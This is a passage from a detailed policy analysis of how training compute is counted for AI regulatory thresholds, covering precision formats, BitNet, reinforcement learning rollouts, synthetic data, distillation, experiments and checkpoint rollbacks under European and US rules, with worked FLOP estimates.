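Averaging the two speeds by their share of the operations would give 3.5, which is 30% too high, because the slower operations take up a disproportionate share of the time. On a GB300, the FP4 peak is six times the BF16 peak, but the correct figure is 3.3 times the BF16 peak. Utilisation measured against the FP4 peak therefore could not exceed 56%, even if the chip never waited for data.

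The format a developer stores the weights in may also differ from the one that determines the speed. DeepSeek-V4's routed experts have 4-bit weights, which the chip multiplies by 8-bit activations. DeepSeek notes that on existing hardware this is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The Kimi K3 card describes a similar combination. An estimator who read "4-bit" and used the FP4 peak speed for these operations would overstate the speed twofold on a GB200 and threefold on a GB300.

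### Training in four bits

Nvidia tested whether 4-bit training works at scale by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. In NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which compensates for the narrow range of 4-bit values. Each run took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens (6ND).

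The 4-bit model's prediction error stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training and ended just over 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did better on several mathematics and multilingual tests but worse on code, where it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests explains the difference on code.

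This is good evidence for equal counting, since the same number of operations produced nearly the same model at half the precision, but it comes from one model and depended on careful engineering. Training failed when Nvidia put every linear layer (the layers that multiply activations by weights) into 4 bits. The successful run kept 16% of those layers in BF16 and also kept attention in higher precision. If a format damaged a model badly, equal counting would overstate how much the operations had improved the model, but developers have little reason to use such a format for a large run.

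The method also adds some operations that 6ND omits. Before calculating weight gradients, the software multiplies small groups of numbers by a 16 × 16 matrix to spread out extreme values. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, this adds about 320,000 operations per token to the 150 million for ordinary training, an increase of about 0.2% that an estimate can safely ignore.

Researchers are still working out the best way to train in 4 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) compares competing recipes. Nvidia's results suggest that switching to BF16 near the end of a run can close the remaining gap in prediction error. A developer who does this should apply the hardware-based formula separately before and after the switch, because peak speed and utilisation will change.

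### Weighting operations by their bits

US export controls on AI chips account for precision. Their measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 whether the calculation uses BF16 (989 × 16) or FP8 (1,979 × 8), so a chipmaker can't lower the score much by quoting the speed for a different format.

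DeepSeek makes a similar adjustment for precision when it compares the compute needed to run its models, which it reports in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". Such figures are useful for that comparison, but a developer who used one as a training total under the European guidelines would break the equal-counting rule.

If a training threshold weighted operations by bits, with 10^25 referring to 16-bit operations, a developer could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in FP8 or 4 × 10^25 in FP4 before reaching it. DeepSeek-V3's total would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to roughly 1.6 × 10^24. On chips whose speed doubles each time the bits halve, weighting would let a regulator estimate the weighted total from chip-hours and the share of peak speed achieved, without knowing the number format.

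But weighting would make the threshold a worse measure of capability. Nvidia's 4-bit and 8-bit models performed almost equally well, yet the 4-bit model's weighted total would be little more than half the 8-bit model's. The threshold would also rise in practice each time developers moved to a smaller format. Weighting by bits is better suited to export controls, which compare chips, than to a threshold meant to identify capable models.

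### BitNet and the 0.16ND formula

Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, a type of language model whose weights have only two values, one positive and one negative. Multiplying by a weight therefore amounts to keeping or flipping a number's sign. They suggest that for large BitNet models, the six in 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16.

They derive this figure from energy use. For a 30-billion-parameter model, a 16-bit multiplication and addition take 7.66 picojoules, while the corresponding BitNet operations take 0.20. The ratio is 38.3, and dividing the six in 6ND by 38.3 gives 0.16. A BitNet model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would then total 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas 6ND gives 1.2 × 10^25.

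An operation that uses less energy is still one operation. The same study recommends counting all operations equally at any precision, and its passage on BitNet advises developers to count the operations they perform instead of converting them into full-precision equivalents. The 0.16 figure is such a conversion. If energy were the right basis for counting, FP8 and FP4 training would also have to be discounted.

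The formula also combines inference and training compute. The study's footnote describes 0.16ND as an estimate of BitNet's inference compute (the compute needed to run the finished model), but the factor of six it starts from includes the backward pass, which is only needed for training. During training, BitNet keeps its gradients in higher precision.

Counting the operations directly gives a much higher figure. With two-valued weights, the forward pass still needs one addition per weight, and so does calculating the activation gradients. The weight gradients need a multiplication and an addition, because neither of the numbers being multiplied is a weight. That makes at least four operations per parameter per token (4ND), or 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. On ordinary chips, which carry out the multiplications anyway, the total is the usual 6ND. Even 4ND is 25 times the study's 0.16ND, so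 a provider should not use the study's figure to show that it is below a European threshold.

### Integer operations

Chips can also train models with whole numbers. Researchers have published methods that use 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and an H100 has the same peak speed for 8-bit integers as for FP8. The wording of the California and New York laws covers integer operations, and the Frontier Model Forum also counts them.

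The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations. Suppose a developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, of which 95% multiplied or added integers. California would count all of them, so the model would exceed its threshold. Read literally, the AI Act would count only the other 5%, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model would fall below the European threshold, even though that threshold is ten times lower than California's.

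The Act's own definition may contradict that reading. Article 3 describes floating-point numbers as integers "scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". Methods for integer training generally store a scale factor with each group of integers to record their real size. When the scale factor is a power of two, an integer and its scale together arguably meet that definition. The argument is weaker when the scale can be any fraction. The Commission's general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities also points towards counting integer operations, but its guidelines never mention them and no court has decided the question.

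For now the gap is mostly theoretical, because FP8 has become a common format for large training runs and the newest 4-bit methods also use floating-point numbers. A provider that trains with integers would be safer counting the integer operations towards the European total and listing them separately, so that the AI Office can see how much of the total depends on the legal interpretation.

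## Adding reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

The calculations so far treat training as forward and backward passes over existing text. In reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and distillation, chips also spend much of their time running a model forward to produce text or scores. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, compared with about 6N for training on one. Generation and training often involve different numbers of tokens, and sometimes different models, so an estimator has to count them separately.

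### A worked example of reinforcement learning

When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the model wrote several answers, or rollouts, to each question. A program or another model then scored them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the software compared each score with the average for that question, and training made above-average answers more likely. If every answer to a question gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so a developer can discard those answers before updating the model.

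Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters answers 10,000 questions 16 times each, and an answer averages 5,000 tokens. That makes 160,000 rollouts and 8 × 10^8 tokens. The developer drops half of the questions because the model answered each of them correctly every time or incorrectly every time.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generate every rollout | 2 × 50 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^8 | 8.0 × 10^19 |
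| Train on the remaining half | 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Total | | 2.0 × 10^20 |

Counting only the update would understate the total by 40%. Including generation but leaving out the discarded rollouts would understate it by 20%, and applying 6ND to every generated token would overstate it by 20%.

The cost per token trained on is 6N plus 2N divided by the share of tokens kept, so generation dominates once a developer discards most of what the model writes:

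| Share of tokens kept | Operations per token trained on | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8N | 25% |
| 50% | 10N | 40% |
| 10% | 26N | 77% |
| 1% | 206N | 97% |

Real systems add further passes. DeepSeek also ran the answers through a reference model, an earlier copy used to keep the new version from drifting too far, which adds 2N operations per token. A reward model adds two operations per token for each of its own active parameters. If the developer updates the model several times from the same rollouts, each update takes another 6N operations per token, but the rollouts are generated only once.

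Long answers also increase the computation that attention needs for each token. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (January 2025), attention in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do once about 5,000 tokens precede the one being generated. Llama 3 70B reaches that point only at about 50,000 tokens. For answers averaging 4,000 tokens, Epoch AI therefore assumed that DeepSeek's model needed 4N operations per generated token instead of 2N.

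### Why generation uses chips poorly

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip must fetch the active weights from memory, and it performs only two operations with each. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, or 1.7 × 10^12 weights in a 16-bit format. When writing a single answer, it can therefore perform at most about 3.4 × 10^12 operations per second, a third of 1% of its peak. In training, the text already exists, so the chip can use each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens.

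Developers narrow the gap by generating many answers at once. But the answers differ in length, so chips that finish early may have to wait for the longest answers. DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens late in the run. It also had to move models in and out of the chips' memory between stages and run programs to check the answers, though it overlapped the checking with other work.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and the inconsistency leaves a wide range for reinforcement learning, from 1% to 20%.

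Applying the pre-training utilisation rate to every chip-hour will overstate the total. Suppose a developer uses 4.2 million H100-hours for pre-training at 40% utilisation and 4 million for reinforcement learning at 5%, both in 16-bit precision. Pre-training takes 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning 0.7 × 10^24, for a total of 6.7 × 10^24. Assuming 40% throughout would give 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

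### Correcting the 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1

The best-known figure for post-training's share of compute is Epoch AI's January 2025 estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1. The estimate compares 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the first phase of reinforcement learning with 3 × 10^24 for pre-training. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many rollouts it used per step, so Epoch AI assumed the same number as in the company's earlier work and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. Erben and colleagues later cited the 20% as a sign that developers were moving compute into post-training.

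A later version of DeepSeek's paper gives the actual settings for R1-Zero, the model this first phase produced. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, not 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions.

| | Epoch AI's assumptions | DeepSeek's published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Average length | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens (still an assumption) |
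| Tokens generated | 2.1 × 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
| FLOP, at 8 per active parameter per token | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^21 |
| Compared with pre-training | 20% | 0.2% |

The true share is probably somewhat higher than 0.2%, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps. In counting eight operations per parameter, Epoch AI also leaves out the reference model and assumes that the first update reuses the forward pass from generation. But even with an average of 10,000 tokens per answer and 12 operations per parameter, the total is only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.7% of pre-training.

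The chip records also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate is too high. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. At their full 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^23 operations, well short of the estimate. Reaching it would have required 84% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is implausible for this kind of work. The corrected totals imply that the chips averaged 2% to 7% of their peak 16-bit speed. Using the 35% that DeepSeek achieved in pre-training would overstate the operations by a factor of 5 to 20.

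R1 itself took another 41,000 chip-hours to train, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000. All this post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the 2.664 million that pre-training took, but probably accounted for less than 1% of the operations. Any published figure for post-training's share therefore needs a unit, since the thresholds count operations, whereas developers usually budget in chip-hours or money.

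### Synthetic data under the European guidelines

If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate that data, including those for discarded samples. In its example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to select the 10.

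At large scale, this rule can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the provider trains a 30-billion-parameter model on the best 1 trillion. The rest of the smaller model's training takes 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Generating 10 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on 1 trillion of them | 0.2 × 10^24 |
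| All other training | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.05 × 10^25 |

A provider that wrongly counted generation only for the tokens it kept would report 8.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That makes sense for data found on the web, but a provider knows which data it generated itself. The guidelines don't specify who must have published the data or when, so the provider in the example could apparently publish its 1 trillion tokens and lower its total to 8.5 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators count those the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

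The Commission also excludes failed synthetic data generation experiments whose results the provider discards. This exclusion is hard to separate from the rule that discarded samples count. If a provider generates 10 trillion tokens with one method and keeps a tenth, the compute for all 10 trillion counts. If it generates 1 trillion tokens with each of ten methods and trains only on the output of the best, it could call the other nine failed experiments and count only a tenth of the compute. The provider's records would have to show whether it was testing methods or selecting data.

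Outsiders can rarely apply the rule on discarded samples because developers seldom publish rejection rates. For R1's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek generated several answers per question and kept about 600,000 correct ones, which contain about 4 billion tokens. The paper does not state how many answers DeepSeek rejected.

A provider that buys data may not know the rejection rate either. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the April 2025 draft, allowed for this by accepting reasonable estimates for data from other companies or their models. The final guidelines drop that passage but let providers use any estimation method that is accurate enough, which should have much the same effect. A buyer could multiply the number of tokens it bought by twice the likely number of active parameters, then adjust for rejected samples.

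### Rollouts, scores and soft labels

The guidelines do not mention rollouts. They probably count as synthetic data, since a model generates them, the developer trains on them and they are rarely public. The Commission's general rule also supports counting them, because it covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Discarded rollouts would then count too, as in the example of the 100 samples. Whether rollouts count is less clear under the narrower definition for models without systemic risk, where a provider near 10^23 FLOP could argue that generating a rollout contributes only indirectly to parameter updates. Erben and colleagues would count them, because rollouts depend on the model's current state.

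The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, but does not mention the compute used to run it. DeepSeek gave its reward model for helpfulness the same architecture as R1 and trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, this training would have taken only 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of V3's pre-training. Running a reward model can add proportionally more compute. In the worked example at the start of this section, scoring all the rollouts with a reward model as large as the main model would take 8 × 10^19 FLOP and raise the total by 40%. The general rule probably covers this compute, since the scores determine each update.

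Some forms of reinforcement learning also train a value function, a second model that predicts how well an unfinished answer will score. The Commission excludes that training too. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models when each one's progress depends on the other, as when one network learns to produce outputs that another misclassifies. Their reasoning seems to apply to a value function that learns alongside the main model. The question doesn't arise for DeepSeek, which chose a method that needs no value function, partly to save compute.

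The largest uncertainty concerns soft labels. In distillation, a student model can learn from text that a teacher model wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities are called soft labels, and producing them requires a forward pass through the teacher for each token. The Commission excludes the training of the teacher but does not mention this labelling. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters labels 20 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion, and the teacher itself trained on 20 trillion tokens:

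| What counts | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Student's training and teacher's labelling | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Both of these and teacher's training | 3.56 × 10^25 |

The student is below the European threshold only if the labelling does not count. Labelling takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times as large, so whether labelling counts will often decide if a small student with a large teacher crosses the threshold.

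The better reading is that the labelling counts. Soft labels are non-public training material that comes from a model's forward passes, and they improve the student. If the labelling didn't count, a provider could avoid the rule on synthetic data by storing the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Erben and colleagues also count the labelling but leave out the training of a teacher that stays fixed.

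### From the April draft to the final exclusion

Casper and colleagues compared accounting standards before the final guidelines appeared, and said the Commission supported including teacher models. They relied on the AI Office's April draft, which doesn't mention teachers or distillation. The draft would have counted activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", and gave synthetic data generation as the example. Their reading was possible, since a teacher's training arguably feeds into the student's.

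Other parts of the draft suggest that the compute used to train a teacher model would not count toward its student's total. The draft excluded activities before the large pre-training run, and a developer usually trains the teacher before the student. It also counted the training of earlier models when a provider combined them or reused their parameters, but a student trained from scratch reuses none of its teacher's parameters.

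Under the European Commission's final text of July 2025, providers need not count compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". The draft had left this question open. The final text is also stricter about generation, since the draft had treated discarded samples only as a problem of estimation.

The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this could let a provider leave out a model's own training compute if the model later learns from its own outputs. The Commission can't have meant this, because the guidelines elsewhere require providers to count any compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

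DeepSeek-R1 shows how much compute the exclusion can leave out. DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning the V3 base model, rather than R1-Zero, on data that included cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero. Under the guidelines, R1-Zero is probably a parent model, so generating those answers would count towards R1's total but R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would not. Excluding that training would remove 101,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for post-training.

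### Should a teacher's training count?

Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for the omission of the teacher's compute. A developer could train a very large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one whose reported compute looks modest. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the teacher's compute to train. More recently, Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

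Casper and colleagues give a weaker example, which is that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the training of R1, which DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3. Most of R1's compute went into pre-training V3's base model, which V3's total already includes. By DeepSeek's figures, the further training of R1-Zero and R1 together took only 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training. Unless the version that taught V3 took far more compute than the published ones, including it would hardly have changed the total.

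In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues argue for leaving out the teacher's training compute because nobody can reliably work out how much it contributes to a student's ability. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers built with 17 models, many of them closed and with secret training compute. They also argue that a company that generates data itself should be treated the same as one that buys similar data, because both train on the same kind of material.

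The attribution argument is less persuasive when the developer also trained the teacher. Casper and colleagues count all the compute the developer used on the project, which the developer knows, so they don't need to divide the teacher's compute according to its effect. Attribution becomes a problem when one teacher has many students. If a teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer used it to train ten small models, counting the teacher in full for each would put all ten above the European threshold, including one small enough to run on a phone. Dividing the teacher's compute by ten would let a developer lower each model's total by making extra students.

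The better argument for excluding the teacher's training compute is equal treatment. If it were included, a company that distils its own teacher would have to count that teacher's training, whereas a competitor that buys outputs from an equally strong model could at most estimate the compute behind them. Casper and colleagues count purchases, but the buyer pays directly for the use of the model, not for its original training. Counting only in-house teachers would encourage developers to buy outputs from others, and the resulting students would be just as capable.

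The Commission's position is therefore defensible if the compute the teacher uses for labelling counts, because this captures the teacher's direct contribution to the student and applies equally to data bought or made in-house. A powerful student could still stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate such a model, but it would first have to learn about the teacher. Listing the teacher's compute separately would give it that information without adding the compute to the student's total.

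The developer of a teacher model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may also have duties for that model, even if it never sells access to it. The April draft quotes a recital of the AI Act that generally exempts models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". If that covers unreleased teachers, the loophole is smaller than Casper and colleagues suggest. The recital does not explain how duties that begin when a model is placed on the market would apply to one that never is.

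### Post-training's share in 2025 and 2026

Estimates for other models vary widely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. It called phi-4 a relatively extreme case because an unusually large share of the training text was synthetic and a stronger model, GPT-4o, generated that text.

Preference tuning is at the low end of the range for added compute. Tülu 405B, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues count 6ND FLOP for the training and 2ND for a reference model, where N is 405 billion parameters and D is about 150 million tokens. The total is 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the 4 × 10^25 they give for the original model. This excludes the compute used to write and grade the answers, which they regard as reusable data.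 Even if that work took a hundred times as much compute as the tuning, it would add only about 0.1%. The tuning still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Compute for reinforcement learning has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute for reasoning training as GPT-4o used for pre-training. But in 2025 it also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that used 1% as much compute as pre-training would catch up in 6 to 10 months. Growth that fast can't continue once it takes up a large part of a developer's chips, so the trend is a poor basis for estimating reinforcement learning's share of training compute in late 2026.

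The clearest report of reinforcement learning overtaking pre-training in 2026 concerns the coding company Cursor. According to a summary of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version, starting from the same pre-trained model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model. If both accounts are right, reinforcement learning for the previous version already took more than about 5% as much compute as pre-training. It is unclear whether Cursor was comparing operations or chip-hours, and the difference matters because reinforcement learning has low utilisation.

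Digital Applied goes further, claiming that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at the leading laboratories in general, which the Cursor example can't establish. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute recent gains in capability mainly to more compute for reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* likewise describes a massive shift from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning. The shift is clear, but neither source gives a percentage, so reinforcement learning's share of training operations at the largest laboratories remains unclear.

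If reinforcement learning used as many operations as pre-training, an estimate based only on pre-training tokens would miss half the total. A model pre-trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would appear well below the European threshold, although its total of 1.2 × 10^25 would be above it. A company that did as much reinforcement learning on somebody else's model would reach three times the one-third threshold for modifiers.

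## Treating experiments, restarts and discarded branches

Developers run many training jobs whose weights never reach a released model. In scaling experiments, they train small models and extrapolate from the results to choose the settings for a large one, as Meta did before training Llama 3.1 405B. They compare data mixtures by training small models on different proportions of code, web text and other material. In an ablation, they remove or change one ingredient to measure its effect. Some large runs fail, and developers sometimes continue a run from a saved checkpoint and then abandon that branch. Most published counting rules leave this work out of training compute, although it often takes more chip time than the final training.

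### How much compute goes into experiments

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI started from leaked investor documents that listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brought research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion.

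It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind models released between April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely number of H100s (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). For most other models, it estimated the number of operations first and converted that into a cost. The final runs came to about $500 million, or 10% of the total.

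That percentage is rough because the documents dated from September 2024, and so included a projection for the last quarter, and because Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the share about 8%. But even the highest value for every GPT-4.5 input gives only $1.2 billion, or 24% of $5 billion. So the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending is much safer than the 10% estimate.

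Two more cases come from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over roughly a year. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 23% of MiniMax's spending and 12% of Z.ai's. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, which may have been between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's total covers only payments to outside compute providers, so its true share may be below 12%.

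Two studies have used internal records to measure how compute was split between development and final training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that development took 82% of the compute for the latest OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its share was 68.5% in pre-training and more than 91% in every post-training stage. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the French laboratory Kyutai's logs for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model. Final training took less than 4% of about 3 million chip-hours, while design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%.

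| Developer or project | Final training's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 10% | Spending on research and development compute |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 23% | Spending on research and development compute |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12% | Spending on research and development compute |
| OLMo, latest generation | 18% | Project compute |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Project chip-hours |
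| BLOOM, an open model from 2022 | 31% | Project compute on one cluster |

Moshi's share is low partly because Kyutai built a new kind of model from scratch. For the more conventional text model inside Moshi, final training took 15.5% of the compute. OLMo's share has fallen as its developers added training stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts development at about 50% for the previous generation, whereas López-Rauhut and colleagues report that final training caused two-thirds of that project's environmental impact. The two figures agree if the 50% means that development was half as large as final training, and therefore a third of the total.

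These shares do not convert directly into operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, losing time to waiting, debugging and failed jobs. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its chip-hours for a final run at 40% utilisation and 90% for experiments at 15%. If the final run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the experiments take 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.4 times as much compute for nine times as many chip-hours.

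Some of the remaining spending goes on compute that counts under European rules. For example, Denain and Wu's remainder includes synthetic data generation, which the European Commission counts if the data is private. The excluded share is therefore smaller than the 77% to 90% that a reader might infer from their figures.

Final-run compute and total development compute can also move in opposite directions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development, including experiments, probably used more. Epoch based the development estimate on a projected rise in OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

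Experiments aren't always small. Moshi's final pre-training run took about 5 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one chip running for a year). By the study's figures, pre-training runs larger than that used about 56 GPU-years in total, so Kyutai must have trained several models at full scale. In contrast, 42% of all runs took less than one GPU-day each and together used almost no compute. A developer that keeps careful records of its few largest runs will therefore account for most of its experimental compute.

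### The exclusion and the reasons for it

The European Commission's guidelines let a provider leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Their examples include exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Because of the word "only", the exclusion does not cover an experiment that also produces weights or data the developer uses later.

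The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". Erben and colleagues also count only the final training run, because they see such branches as advancing the field in general, much as earlier research does. Similarly, DeepSeek's technical report states that the published cost of V3, widely quoted as $6 million, covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablations.

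The main reason for the exclusion is that developers can use the same knowledge in many models. If a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to find a better data mixture and then applies it to three models, there is no way to calculate how much of that compute belongs to each. A competitor who reads about the mixture can also train an identical model without repeating the experiments, so counting them would give two equally capable models different totals.

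Counting experiments would also put much smaller models above the thresholds. At Moshi's ratio, and assuming equal utilisation throughout, a project whose final run used only 4 × 10^23 FLOP would use 10^25 FLOP in total.

Casper and colleagues would nevertheless count all the compute a developer uses "upstream of the final AI system". They argue that excluding discarded branches lets developers hide substantial parts of their work, and that activities far removed from the final run can still be integral to a model's capabilities. The figures above support both points. Experiments use a great deal of compute, and developers run them because they make the final run more effective. Two models with the same final-run compute may differ in ability because one developer did far more research.

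The paper acknowledges that basic research is a grey area, since a company's research is never fully separate from its individual products. It proposes requiring developers to submit an itemised report explaining what they counted and why.

Such a report would be useful, but it doesn't require adding experiments to the total. Lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP when pre-training accounted for nearly all of the compute that estimators usually counted. If experiments counted, the threshold would have to rise several-fold to cover the same models, and the right increase would differ between developers. If developers listed experimental compute separately, a regulator could see how much research lay behind a model, and the totals would stay comparable.

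The California and New York definitions seem to leave out separate experiments, but neither statute mentions failed runs or rollbacks.

### Borderline cases

In the table, "stated" means the text covers the case directly, and "inferred" means the entry is an interpretation of more general wording. Casper and colleagues' rule would count the developer's compute in every row.

| Case | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
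|---|---|---|---|
| Large run fails and restarts from scratch | Excluded (inferred) | Excluded (stated) | Excluded (stated) |
| Steps lost when a run returns to an earlier checkpoint | Excluded (inferred) | Excluded (inferred) | Excluded (inferred) |
| Branch later averaged into the model | Counts (stated) | Counts (stated) | Counts (inferred) |
| Best of several branches released, others dropped | Unclear | Others excluded (stated) | Others excluded (stated) |
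| Experiment's checkpoint becomes the product's base | Counts (stated) | Counts (stated) | Counts (inferred) |
| AI agents run tuning experiments and apply the results | Unclear | Excluded (inferred) | Excluded (inferred) |

### Rollbacks after a fault

Developers save checkpoints so that they can return to one when hardware fails, training becomes unstable or they discover bad data. They then lose the steps after that checkpoint and have to repeat or replace them. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters has trained on 12 trillion tokens when engineers find that the last 1.5 trillion were corrupted. They return to the checkpoint at 10.5 trillion and continue until the model has trained on 16 trillion.

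| Tokens counted | 6ND |
|---|---|
| 16 trillion that shaped the final weights | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 17.5 trillion that the chips processed | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The European guidelines don't mention rollbacks. They require providers to count compute that directly contributes to parameter updates "in the model". The lost steps updated parameters, but the developer discarded those updates, so the released model contains nothing from them. The most natural reading is that the lost steps don't count, which would put this model just below the European threshold.

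If a run is rolled back to a checkpoint and the training software resets its step counter to match, multiplying steps by batch size gives only the tokens that shaped the final model. Chip-hours still include the time spent on the discarded steps unless the developer subtracts it. A provider close to a threshold should record the tokens that shaped the final model, the total tokens processed, and the reason for each rollback.

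If the lost steps included generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, the developer might keep those rollouts and train on them after the rollback. The compute used to generate them should then count, as it does for other private synthetic data, even though the compute used for the discarded weight updates doesn't.

### Branches that return to the model

Near the end of training, a developer may train several branches from one checkpoint and then average their weights. A branch that looked like an experiment becomes part of the final model if its weights are included in the average. As with other merged models, the total is the compute used to reach the shared checkpoint plus the compute used to train each averaged branch from there.

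Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then runs three branches of 0.8 × 10^24 each. If it averages two and discards the third, the total is 9.6 × 10^24. If it averages all three, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The guidelines set no minimum weight in the average, so the third branch appears to count in full even if its weight is only 1%.

Branches are harder to classify when a developer trains several and releases only the best. Suppose five branches, each using 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, start from the same model, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Counting only the released branch gives a total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all five gives 1.1 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues would exclude the four unreleased branches as discarded.

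The Commission's position on discarded branches is less certain because it counts discarded samples of synthetic data, and the same reasoning could apply to branches. The rule on samples covers only data, and excluding discarded branches fits better with how the guidelines treat experiments. But a provider would find it hard to explain why rejected samples count and rejected branches don't, especially if software chose which branches to keep.

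### An experiment that becomes the product

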